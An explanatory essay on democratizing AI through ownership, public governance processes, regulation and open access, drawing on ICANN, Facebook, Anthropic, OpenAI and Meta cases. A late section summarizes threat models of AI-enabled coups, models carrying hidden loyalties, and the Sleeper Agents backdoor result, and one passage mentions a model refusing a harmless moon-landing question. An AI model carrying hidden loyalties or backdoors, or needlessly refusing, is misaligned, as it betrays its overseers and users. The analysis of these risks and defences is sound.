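The vouchers explain only part of this. In 1995, under a separate program known as loans for shares, the government auctioned stakes in some of the most valuable oil and metal companies to well-connected bankers at prices far below their worth.

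The same could happen if a government gave everyone AI shares that they could sell at once. People with urgent bills would sell first, probably to people who already had money. A government could prevent this by banning sales or holding the shares in a fund, but whoever managed the fund would control its votes.

### Index funds

Index funds have had this effect without a government plan. An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, such as the 500 large American companies in the S&P 500. Millions of savers own the fund, but its manager usually votes the shares.

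In "The Specter of the Giant Three" (2019), Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst studied the three largest asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. The managers' combined average stake in S&P 500 companies rose from 5.2% in 1998 to 20.5% in 2017. They cast about 25% of the votes, because many other shareholders do not vote. Bebchuk and Hirst projected that their share of votes would reach about 34% within a decade and 41% within two.

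The increase then seems to have slowed. In a later paper, Bebchuk and Hirst put the three managers' median stake at 21.9% at the end of 2021, with 24.9% of the votes. BlackRock alone managed about $14 trillion at the end of 2025, and BlackRock and Vanguard together held roughly a sixth of Nvidia's shares that year.

Bebchuk and Hirst worry that these managers do too little with their votes. Suppose a manager charges savers 0.05% a year and holds $10 billion of a company's shares. If it spends time and money improving how the company is run, and the shares rise 1%, savers gain $100 million but the manager earns only $50,000 more in fees each year. The manager may also want to sell retirement plans to the same company. So it has good reason to side with the company's executives in most disputes, and spreading ownership among millions of savers can leave those executives with more power.

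BlackRock and Vanguard now let some investors choose a voting policy for their shares. Those who don't choose one generally leave the decision to the manager. Even an active group of investors would have little effect at a company like Meta, where one person has most of the votes.

### Bargaining power without work

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in "The Intelligence Curse" (2025) that people may lose the power to demand a share of the profits at all. Governments now depend on taxes from people's work, and companies depend on the work itself, so both have reasons to pay for schools, health care and other things that make people more productive. Workers can also strike if they are treated badly. In some oil-rich countries, rulers get most of their money from oil, so they need their citizens less and invest less in them.

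Drago and Laine think that AI that can do most jobs could have the same effect in every country. Companies would first stop hiring junior staff and then replace more senior workers. As income from AI replaced income from labor, governments and companies would have less reason to care whether people were healthy, educated or content. A basic income would then depend on the goodwill of whoever paid it. Drago and Laine recommend AI tools that keep people economically useful and stronger democratic institutions, which they say Norway had before it became rich from oil.

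One reply is that income and assets also give people power, because people can use them to fund political organization. If 1% of Americans each gave $100 from a $1,000 AI dividend, they would raise about $340 million for campaigns, lawyers and lobbyists. By comparison, Leading the Future, a political group funded by the AI industry, raised $125 million in 2025. People with savings can also afford to protest for longer or leave an abusive employer.

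The evidence from oil states is also less clear than the comparison suggests. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Others, including Michael Ross, find that oil has helped authoritarian governments survive, particularly since the 1970s.

The reply works better for assets people own than for payments they receive. A government can cut a dividend in one budget, but it usually has to change property law or defy the courts to take someone's shares. Even so, money does not fully replace the power to strike. Dockworkers can shut down a port by refusing to work, but people who lived on dividends could not. AI companies and their owners could also outspend those people. Sanders told reporters that the industry's ability to spend against its opponents in elections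 already makes it harder to negotiate with AI executives.

American workers' share of national income is falling. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times. This doesn't show that AI caused the decline. The share had already fallen by several percentage points between 2000 and the early 2010s, long before chatbots, and economists disagree about how much to blame automation, trade, weaker unions and the growth of very profitable companies. Workers' pay can rise while their share of income falls, if profits rise faster. Some of those profits go to workers who own stock, but the richest tenth of American households own nearly 90% of household-owned stock.

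## Democratizing governance: votes, assemblies, boards and law

People can receive AI dividends or own AI shares and still have no influence over what AI companies do. Democratizing governance would give them that influence directly, and Seger and colleagues rank it above the other kinds of democratization. Companies and governments have tried surveys, assemblies, elections, special boards and laws. These differ mainly in what they can compel AI companies to do.

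A company that consults people can ignore their views. A duty to answer goes slightly further. Meta, for example, has promised to reply publicly within 60 days to policy recommendations from its Oversight Board, a panel of outsiders that reviews its decisions about posts. It may still reject the recommendations. People with a veto can stop a decision but can't replace it with a better one. The power to appoint or dismiss leaders can affect every decision they make, including ones that nobody foresaw.

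### Levels of binding force

In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) use a six-level scale to rate how far a company or government has handed a decision to a democratic process. They define a democratic process as one in which participants are in some sense equal at an essential stage. The levels engineers use for self-driving cars inspired the scale.

| Level | What the democratic process does |
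|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing. The company decides alone |
| 1 | Informs the company, which chooses the question and interprets the answer |
| 2 | Writes a decision that takes effect unless the company changes or vetoes it under rules set in advance |
| 3 | Makes a decision that the company can't veto, if it is feasible and answers the question asked |
| 4 | Also starts automatically under set conditions, for example before the release of a model |
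| 5 | Also decides when and how people make such decisions |

Consultation is Level 1, and so is advice that a company must answer but may reject. A public veto would be a narrow Level 3 decision. The power to appoint directors has no single level, because each rating covers one type of decision and directors make many.

A higher level is not always better, because a binding process can lock in a bad decision if the participants are badly informed or unrepresentative. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess the quality of a process separately from its level. Meta's Oversight Board reaches Level 4 when it rules on individual posts, but Meta did not design it to represent the public.

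ICANN and Facebook went beyond consultation long before today's AI companies existed. Neither reached Level 5, because each kept the power to change the rules.

### ICANN's elections

ICANN, which oversees the internet's master list of domain names, began in 1998 as a California nonprofit and took over work that the US government had controlled through contractors. According to the Carter Center's *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections for Five Seats*, the government's plan was that technical and commercial organizations would choose nine of the 18 board members, and the other nine would represent individual internet users.

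A temporary, appointed board set the election rules. In November 1999 it favored letting users elect a council, which would then choose the directors. After nonprofit groups objected, the board agreed to direct elections, but for only five of the nine seats, one for each region of the world. Membership was free and open to anyone with an email address and a postal address that ICANN could verify. Applicants received a code by post and had to enter it online before they could vote.

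ICANN had expected 5,000 to 10,000 members, but more than 158,000 people applied. Its system could not handle the demand, and an unknown number of people failed to register. Of the 76,502 people who activated their memberships, 34,035 (44%) voted in October 2000 (ICANN, 2000). The company that ran the vote said turnout in similar private elections was usually 13 to 18%.

In ICANN's board election, Africans cast 130 votes and people in the Asia-Pacific region cast 17,745, but each region got one director. The committee that designed the election expected a later worldwide vote for the remaining four seats to balance this, but that vote never took place. The nine original directors chose four of themselves to stay instead. "They promised us nine," the law professor Michael Froomkin complained in The Harvard Crimson's *Wilson's Tenure at ICANN Criticized* (2000).

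Users elected two outspoken critics of ICANN, Andy Mueller-Maguhn in Europe and Karl Auerbach in North America. Auerbach later sued ICANN for access to its corporate records and won in July 2002, but by then the board had decided to end the elections.

ICANN's board turned against elections at a meeting in Ghana on March 14, 2002. ICANN's *ALSC Report and At Large* (2002) gives the board's reasons, including cost and the danger of relying on "an easily captureable pool of self-selected and largely unverifiable voters." Auerbach wrote in *Diary* (2002) that the board did not publish the resolutions in advance and that most of them reached directors only a few hours before the meeting.

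In June a committee's plan, ICANN's *A Blueprint for Reform* (2002), proposed a board of 15 voting members, with eight chosen by a nominating committee, six chosen by specialist organizations, and ICANN's president in the remaining seat. Nii Quaynor, the director African users had elected, was one of the plan's four authors. The board approved it without amendment (Wagner, 2002, *Directors Approve Lynn Reform*). Under the new bylaws, which took effect in December, users no longer elected any directors.

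The board had some reason to worry. The Carter Center called the election largely open, competitive and transparent, but found that the registration system made the voter list virtually impossible to check. The 34,035 voters were also a tiny fraction of the world's internet users. But ICANN could have improved the voter list, and four of the directors who judged the elections held seats meant for users' representatives.

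Users later regained some power. Since 2010, ICANN's user groups have chosen one voting director. In 2016, when the US government gave up its remaining oversight of ICANN, new bylaws let those groups join with others to remove directors and block some rule changes.

### Facebook's votes

Facebook introduced voting after users protested in February 2009 against new terms that seemed to let it keep using their information after they left. Facebook (2009) promised that a vote would be binding if more than 30% of active users took part, but it excluded decisions about its products from voting. Later proposals would go to a vote only if more than 7,000 people commented, according to EPIC's *Facebook Users Force Vote on Privacy Changes* (2012).

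| Vote | Active users | Turnout | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009, on new terms | About 200 million | 0.32% | 74% in favor | Adopted the new terms |
| June 2012, on terms and privacy | More than 900 million | 0.04% (342,632 people) | 87% against | Adopted the changes |
| December 2012, on changes that included an end to voting | 1.06 billion | 0.06% (668,872 people) | 88% against | Adopted the changes |

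None of Facebook's votes came close to the 30% turnout threshold. In 2009, voters agreed with Facebook, and it accepted the result anyway (*Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did*, Los Angeles Times, 2009). It also said it would consider lowering the threshold (*Facebook's Terms and the Future*, ABC News). But the threshold was still 30% in 2012, when voters disagreed with Facebook and it treated their votes as advice.

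Facebook's December 2012 user vote would have been binding only if about 318 million people had voted, more than the population of the United States. Facebook said it had told users about the vote by email and in their news feeds. *A Democracy called Facebook?* (Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos) analyzed 5,269 comments and found many complaints about poor notice. Some users found the email in their spam folder a day after voting ended. Only three of Facebook's 12 policy drafts went to a vote.

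Schrage (2012), in *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*, wrote that Facebook wanted to end the system because the comment threshold encouraged people to write many comments rather than good ones, and because Facebook had become a public company answerable to regulators around the world. The first reason was fair, since campaigners had organized floods of comments, but Facebook could have polled a random sample of users instead. A sample of 1,000 would usually have measured opinion to within about three percentage points, whereas the 30% rule in effect counted everyone who didn't vote as accepting Facebook's decision.

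In both cases, the organization that granted these voting rights could also take them away. Low turnout can't fully explain why the rights disappeared, because ICANN's turnout was high.

### The public's constitution for Claude

AI companies have mostly avoided the turnout problem by recruiting participants, but they ask for advice instead of holding binding votes. In the best-documented case, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to write a "constitution" for a language model. A constitution is a list of principles that a company uses in training to teach the model which of two answers to prefer.

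Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They left out people who had never heard of generative AI, because such people had given poor answers in a trial. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and unsuitable ideas, which left 275 statements.

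To choose among them, the researchers sorted participants into two groups of like-minded people. They estimated the share of each group that agreed with a statement, then multiplied the two shares to get its score. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the score was 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the cutoff of 0.723. A statement with support from everyone in one group but only half of the other would score 0.5.

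*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The multiplication protects a group whose members vote alike, but people with an unusual need may be scattered across both groups and lose in each. The researchers also made important choices themselves. They set the cutoff to keep 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, and they did not ask participants what the model should do when principles conflict.

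The public's constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's. It put more emphasis on objectivity and on people with disabilities, and it more often described good behavior instead of forbidding bad behavior. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did about equally well on general knowledge and math, and people who tried them found them about equally helpful. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

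Public input can therefore change a model's behavior without making it less capable. But this was a research model, and Anthropic did not have to use the result in its products. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic used one of the public's principles to train a model it released. They put the project at Level 1 and suggest that Anthropic could have reached Level 2 by setting rules in advance for accepting or rejecting the public's choices.

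The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own form of public deliberation, also doubts that participants knew enough about language models. It cites vague proposals such as "AI should be more convenient." It adds that a constitution affects only part of a model's training, so the public had no say in the rest.

### OpenAI's grants and Meta's forums

In *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), OpenAI offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in letting the public help set rules for AI. It limited the program to questions about model behavior, such as when a chatbot should give medical advice, and said it did not intend the results to be binding, at least for now.

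OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 teams applied for grants, and that many of the winners found that opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day. People recruited online were also more optimistic about AI, which could bias the results. One team produced guidelines that more than 72% of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported, even on vaccine information. OpenAI formed a team to build public input into its models.

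That work led to a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, described in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). Participants ranked possible answers to difficult prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of an AI model that followed the Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time, though this may overstate support for the rules, because the AI model had learned from data about people's preferences.

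After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask participants whether its final proposals matched what they had meant. It was also less willing to change its highest-ranking rules, which users can't override. The survey changed the Model Spec, but OpenAI chose the questions and could reject any answer.

Meta's community forums give participants more time to think. In one held in October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States learned about chatbots, discussed them in small groups and questioned experts, answering the same survey before and after. Most found it acceptable for a chatbot to use past conversations to improve its answers if it told people it was doing so. Ovadya and colleagues, two of whom worked at Meta, put the forums at Level 1 because they only inform Meta's decisions.

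None of these projects let people decide whether a company should train or release a powerful model, what it should charge, or whom it could cut off. Public criticism can achieve more than a formal process, as it did when Anthropic dropped its plan for hidden limits on Fable 5.

### Boards with the power to dismiss

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the most power of all, because it could dismiss the chief executive. On November 17, 2023, four of its six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

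Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and its supplier of computing power, offered to hire Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. They had money at stake, because OpenAI was preparing to let them sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

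The directors had acted within their legal powers, but OpenAI could not continue as before without its staff and Microsoft's computing power. Altman's supporters could threaten to leave, but the board had no comparable threat. Teece's theory of complementary assets also suggests that legal control of an organization is worth less when other people control what it needs.

Public officials had more success in limiting OpenAI's later restructuring. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware oversee charities in their states and could challenge the plan. Voters elect both of them, unlike OpenAI's directors. In May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general, OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control. The final agreement in October also kept a safety committee that can stop the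 release of a model.

At Anthropic, a Long-Term Benefit Trust holds special shares that let it choose some of the company's directors. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees would have no financial stake in the company and would elect a majority of the board within four years. The trustees choose their own successors.

The trust could stop investors from putting profit ahead of safety, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent. The public has no vote, so the trust would not count as a democratic process under Ovadya and colleagues' definition. If it opposed leaders whom employees and investors supported, it could face the same difficulty as OpenAI's board.

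### The case against more participation

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes the general call for more public participation in "Against 'Democratizing AI'" (2023). The paper makes five objections.

1. Much of AI does not need special democratic approval. Governments have to justify the power they hold over citizens, but an app that recommends films does not have power of that kind.
2. Participation duplicates existing institutions, because legislatures, courts and regulators can already govern AI.
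3. It takes time and money, so people who have more of both may have more influence.
4. It can be morally shortsighted, since participants may overlook problems or harm people outside the group.
5. It is the wrong remedy for many injustices. Someone who loses a job to a biased hiring program needs an enforceable right more than a seat in a discussion group.

Himmelreich would instead make public administration more democratic, for example by requiring agencies to explain their decisions and answer for them. Selecting participants at random and paying them can reduce the problem of unequal time, but doing so does not resolve the other objections.

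The claim that participation is redundant is weaker for frontier AI, because companies still make many of the most important decisions. Ovadya and colleagues reply that companies have more of the relevant information and can act faster than governments. They think democratic processes are most useful where a decision has large effects on people who can't easily avoid them. This is a good reason to involve the public, but the company projects have so far not covered most such decisions.

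Participation may also make a company look accountable without giving anyone power over it. Sherry Arnstein's "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" (1969) made a similar complaint about American city planning and classed consultation as a form of tokenism. The Odyssean Institute compares OpenAI's program to market research.

A consultation may still improve a product, and OpenAI said its grants should complement regulation, not replace it. A consultation would be harmful if a company used it to persuade lawmakers that they did not need to act. No evidence from these projects shows that this has happened, but companies have a clear incentive to do it, because advice burdens a company much less than a law it has to obey.

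### Data-center votes

Local voters have recently made decisions that AI companies can't simply ignore. On November 3, 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 measures to restrict data center construction, and they voted against the industry on nearly all of them, according to CNBC figures in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Capital B reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents elsewhere worried about electricity bills, water and pollution.

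These votes gave residents something close to a veto over local construction, but no say over what a company could train or release. A developer may be able to build in another town, and a state legislature could overrule local restrictions.

The votes may increase concentration of computing power. If many towns refuse new data centers, existing ones become more valuable, which helps the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute. A large company can also search for sites across the country, while a smaller competitor may have money for only one project. Residents can have good reasons to refuse a data center, but refusing one does not necessarily weaken the largest companies.

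### What Congress could let the government block

Several proposals in Congress would apply to the models themselves, but none was law in early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The fourth proposal in the table goes further.

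| Proposal | What it would let the government stop |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Dangerous models, though the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | The release of any advanced model without prior approval |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Dangerous models, and increases in capability above a limit the government could set |
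| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Superintelligent AI, systems with certain "precursor" traits, and advanced AI development during a pause |

The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to others. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

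The effect of a slow regulator depends on who has to act first. Under the MONITOR Act, a company could not release an advanced model until the government approved it, so a slow regulator would delay the release. If the government has to prove that a model is dangerous, a slow regulator lets the release go ahead. A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have favored companies by taking the second approach. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

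Any of these powers would make AI companies easier to check, but would also give the government more power, which it could abuse. To prevent another unexplained order like the one that suspended Fable 5, a law could require the regulator to publish its reasons and let companies and affected users appeal.

### Regulatory capture and compliance costs

The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Economists call this regulatory capture. A company may help write the rules, offer jobs to regulators or supply expertise that the government lacks. Anthropic drafted a bill that would have overridden some state laws, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. After this criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it said was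 not precise enough.

Rules can also favor large companies without any lobbying. Suppose every developer had to spend $5 million on safety tests. That would be 0.05% of sales for a company with $10 billion in annual sales, but half of sales for one with $10 million. The small company might give up, leaving the large one with less competition.

Europe's data-protection law had a similar effect for a time. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) studied more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that supplied services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement began in 2018, websites used 15% fewer of these services for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the effect disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, where regulators paid the most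 attention.

Lawmakers can exempt small companies from the most expensive duties. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, applies some of its requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Such thresholds protect small companies, but a small company can also build a dangerous model.

Binding rules can constrain incumbents, despite the danger of capture. In March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding more privacy information, a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, and an age check. Unlike Facebook in 2012, OpenAI could not treat the decision as advice.

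## Whether wide access to AI protects against a seizure of power

A company that dominates a market still has to obey courts and legislatures, and voters can elect people who will change the law. A group that seized control of the state could remove these checks, perhaps permanently. So far, anyone who tried to seize such control has needed help from many people. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers sent to parliament held back, and within hours 190 lawmakers got inside and voted to end it.

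Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials who follow orders, and workers who pay taxes. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now leads a team at OpenAI that studies concentration of power, argues in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026) that AI could end this dependence. If machines did the fighting and the paperwork, and data centers produced the revenue, a government would no longer have to bargain with soldiers, officials or the public. Ball thinks people could keep the right to vote and still lose most of their influence.

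### How a small group could take power

"AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. A president or general could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. Armed robots under the South Korean president's command would not have held back as some soldiers did when he declared martial law in December 2024.

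The leaders of an AI company could also build hidden loyalties into their systems. Even if an army thoroughly tested a military AI it bought from the company, the system might later side with the company's leaders. The "Sleeper Agents" experiment showed that a hidden behavior, such as writing insecure code when the prompt gives a certain year, can survive standard safety training, although this behavior is much simpler than helping with a coup.

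Finally, a few people in a company or government could have exclusive access to AI that is better than human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuasion or hacking. They could use it to gain power gradually until nobody could stop them. If AI also did most AI research, their lead could grow quickly.

| Route to power | What could block it | Which democratization helps |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing people with AI that obeys one leader | Limits on what officials may automate, AI trained to refuse illegal orders, and a rule that several people must approve the use of force | Governance |
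| Hidden loyalties | Independent inspection of models and how companies train them, and purchases from several suppliers | Development, if developers publish data and code, and governance |
| Exclusive access | Similar systems in the hands of courts, legislatures and competing companies | Use and development |

Davidson and colleagues recommend most of these measures, but the last column goes beyond their report. The table omits profit sharing because a dividend would block none of these routes. A public wealth fund could even make exclusive access easier to get if the president chose who voted its shares.

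Downloadable models are only a partial defense against secret loyalties. Outsiders can inspect the weights but may not recognize a hidden loyalty in them. Most new open models also derive from a few originals, so a loyalty hidden in one popular model could spread to thousands of others.

### What openness does to a race

Exclusive access is less likely if developers share their work, but sharing has other effects too. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considered how openness would affect two problems. The control problem is how to make AI do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that the people who control powerful AI use it for the common good.

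If every developer can use the same algorithms and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data. The leader is then less far ahead and has more close competitors, so a small group is less likely to monopolize advanced AI. Preventing such a monopoly was one of the stated reasons for founding OpenAI.

A smaller lead also makes it harder for a developer to be cautious. Suppose a developer needs six months to make a finished system safe. With a lead of a year, it can stop and do the work, but with a lead of four months, it would end up two months behind a competitor that kept going. The developer has a similar problem if the safe version runs more slowly. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will skip the safety work, and the harder it is for all of them to agree to wait.

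Open models are probably not the main source of this pressure today. Kimi K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Without open models, each of those two companies would still risk falling behind the other if it paused.

Bostrom expected openness to make computing power matter more. He thought this would favor existing governments, elites and ordinary people roughly in proportion to their wealth, because computing power was fairly widely distributed and money could buy it. But five companies now own most of the world's AI compute, so they would have a large advantage if everyone had the same code.

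The result could be different if computing power were plentiful and only one more idea were needed to build superintelligent AI. Large groups would have the best chance if research were secret, because each group would have to make every discovery itself. With open research, a small group could take the lead by adding the last idea to everyone else's work. So openness can make it either easier or harder for outsiders to overtake established powers.

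Openness could also make it harder for countries to act together. Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world with a single decision-making body at the top, which could be democratic or tyrannical. Such a body could ban a weapon that is cheap to make and hard to defend against. With many independent powers, one of them might eventually use it. Bostrom therefore tentatively judged the political effects of openness to be negative overall for someone who mainly wants to prevent human extinction or a similar disaster, even though openness makes capture by a small group less likely.

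A developer could try to get the benefits of openness now and close its research when AI becomes dangerous. But Bostrom points out that openness isn't a credible promise to share advanced AI if the developer can close its research at any time.

His analysis is mostly about publishing code and research, but a company that publishes only a model's weights gives away less. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls opposing OpenAI's original plan to be open because he expected that anyone with the algorithms could become a leading developer. Today people can use an open model but usually can't improve it enough to compete with the leading developers. This makes open weights less dangerous than Alexander once feared, but a weaker defense against whoever trains the next model.

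### What a few months are worth

A lead of a few months matters more when AI improves quickly. By Mozilla's estimates, closed models are 4.4 months ahead of open ones and can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long, assuming the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 5.5 months. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, closed models could handle tasks 2.3 times as long as open models can. METR found that the best public models could complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. A model 4.4 months behind could complete tasks of up to about 12 hours.

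The true gap may be larger because these estimates usually compare public models. A company has its best model before the public does, and may never release it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were still in internal testing. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's employees did not notice the break-in for several days. The table shows what happens if the leader also has an unreleased model three months ahead of its public one. The last column assumes that AI has greatly sped up AI research.

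| Lead over open models | Length doubles every 5.5 months | Every 3.6 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 months | 1.7 times | 2.3 times | 21 times |
| 7.4 months, including the unreleased model | 2.5 times | 4.2 times | 169 times |

The leader can also run more copies of a model. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips, about 158 times as many as Alps, the Swiss public supercomputer. If both ran the same model and each copy needed one chip, OpenAI could run 1.7 million copies and Alps fewer than 11,000. Publishing the weights would not narrow this gap. However, OpenAI needs most of its chips for customers and research, so a few insiders who diverted them for a coup would have trouble hiding it.

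A lag matters less once a model is good enough for the job. If a model can already find nearly every serious flaw in a hospital's software, a better one adds little protection. A lag would also matter less if progress slowed. With a doubling time of two years, a lag of 4.4 months would amount to a factor of only 1.14. But if a group could seize power in three weeks, an equally good open model released four months later would come too late.

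### Wide distribution as a counterweight

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety, argues in *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026) that nobody should have a monopoly on intelligence, including a well-meaning company, a government or the AI itself. Barak compares today's AI to the large computers of the 1960s, which many people on the left hated and associated with the military. Hobbyists in California later helped create the personal computer, but AI is moving toward ever larger data centers, so Barak fears that concentrated power could be the default.

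Barak takes the risks of AI seriously but distrusts claims that safety requires central control. There were real Soviet spies in the United States during the McCarthy era and real terrorists when the National Security Agency expanded its surveillance, but Barak thinks the loss of freedom was not worth it in either case. He wants companies to build the distribution of power into AI from the start, but does not explain how in the essay.

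Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a more specific proposal in "My techno-optimism" (2023) to speed up technologies that favor defense and do not depend on a central authority, such as secure software and better protection against airborne disease. If these worked well, people would have less reason to accept one powerful protector. Konwinski adds that a company that controls the most advanced AI can start to see itself as the technology's governor, even if thoughtful people run it.

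The attack on Hugging Face gives some support to the idea that wide access to AI can act as a counterweight. Hugging Face's staff used an open model, GLM-5.2, to investigate. It was probably weaker than the models behind the attack, but it only had to be good enough to analyze the logs. However, the model helped only after the attack, and the case does not show that an open model could have prevented it.

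Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, doubts that open models disperse power. A company or an army can download an open model too, and can run far more copies than a citizen can. A million people with models on their laptops would also have to agree on what to do, while someone who controlled a large data center could direct every copy running there at once.

Open models may help more early in a seizure of power than later. At first, the people behind it may still depend on secrecy, and journalists, opposition parties and courts could use their own AI to uncover illegal orders or hacking. Once the group commands armed machines, open models on other people's laptops will not stop it, and it matters more who can order those machines to stop.

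### Ball's argument about investment

Ball wants power held by actors strong enough to check one another, rather than dispersed as widely as possible. He thinks open models could undermine this arrangement. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, he wrote that open-weight models were "inherently decelerationist," in a passage Nathan Lambert quotes in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. Lambert explains that cheap open models reduce closed developers' profits, which leaves them less to spend on new models. Investors also expect these companies to be worth less, so they provide less money.

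Suppose a model costs $3 billion to train and an equally good open model appears four months later. If the developer can charge extra only during those four months, it has to earn $750 million a month above its running costs to recover the training cost. If the open model takes eight months, the developer needs half as much per month.

Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Ball also argued that a world dominated by open models could end in "full AI communism." According to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), he meant that the state would provide AI as public infrastructure. Presumably, if no company could recover the cost of training a model, only governments would pay for it. A government that already commands the army and the police would then also decide which models to build.

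Truth on the Market rejects both of Ball's claims and argues that they rest on a misunderstanding of how markets create value. Lambert accepts that open models will reduce investment but thinks this is good for society, because slower progress gives people more time to deal with new abilities and leaves AI companies with less power. He does not expect the effect to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies.

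Companies can also have commercial reasons to fund open models. Moonshot had so little computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers three days after introducing K3. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets such a company spread its model through other companies' servers while still selling subscriptions and API access.

Open models have not yet left closed developers short of money. American businesses' spending on AI has kept growing fast, and the three largest model sellers have gained market share. Investment might have grown faster without open models, though, and more customers could still switch to them. Ball has an interest in this argument because OpenAI earns most of its money from closed models, although Lambert describes him as personally supportive of open ones.

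The concern about governments is harder to dismiss, because a state can gain a lot of control over the supply of open models without paying for them. Beijing, for example, has power over Chinese developers' releases.

### When dangerous abilities spread too

Wide access also gives dangerous abilities to people who want to misuse them. Suppose each person or group with a certain AI model has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a disaster with it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 1% with 10 holders and about 63% with 1,000. This is a strong argument for keeping the number of holders small if one misuse could kill millions, but a much weaker one if the likely damage is a stolen password that the victim can change.

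*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* claims that broad access to AI necessarily favors defenders over attackers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a ban on open models but rejected this claim. He thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers, according to Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*.

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) is more optimistic about defenders. Saxe points out that they outnumber attackers, have more chips and can check their own software before releasing it. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organization, so they may gain less from AI. Saxe wants companies to offer advanced security abilities widely through closed models, where they can watch for abuse, and wants American companies to release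 more open models.

This argument works less well for biological weapons. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw in a day, but a new vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute. Alexander still expects a small attack to lead governments to act before a catastrophe. He notes that the median number of deaths in the bioterrorist attacks listed on Wikipedia is zero, and argues that AI would probably make such attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly. But he admits that attacks are rare and AI improves quickly, so a catastrophe might happen without a small attack first.

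Lambert and Alexander both see the gap between closed and open models as useful protection. If the best closed model can do something dangerous, society has several months to prepare before an open model can do it too. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly describes a "defender's window" for giving defenders advanced AI before powerful hacking abilities become widely available.

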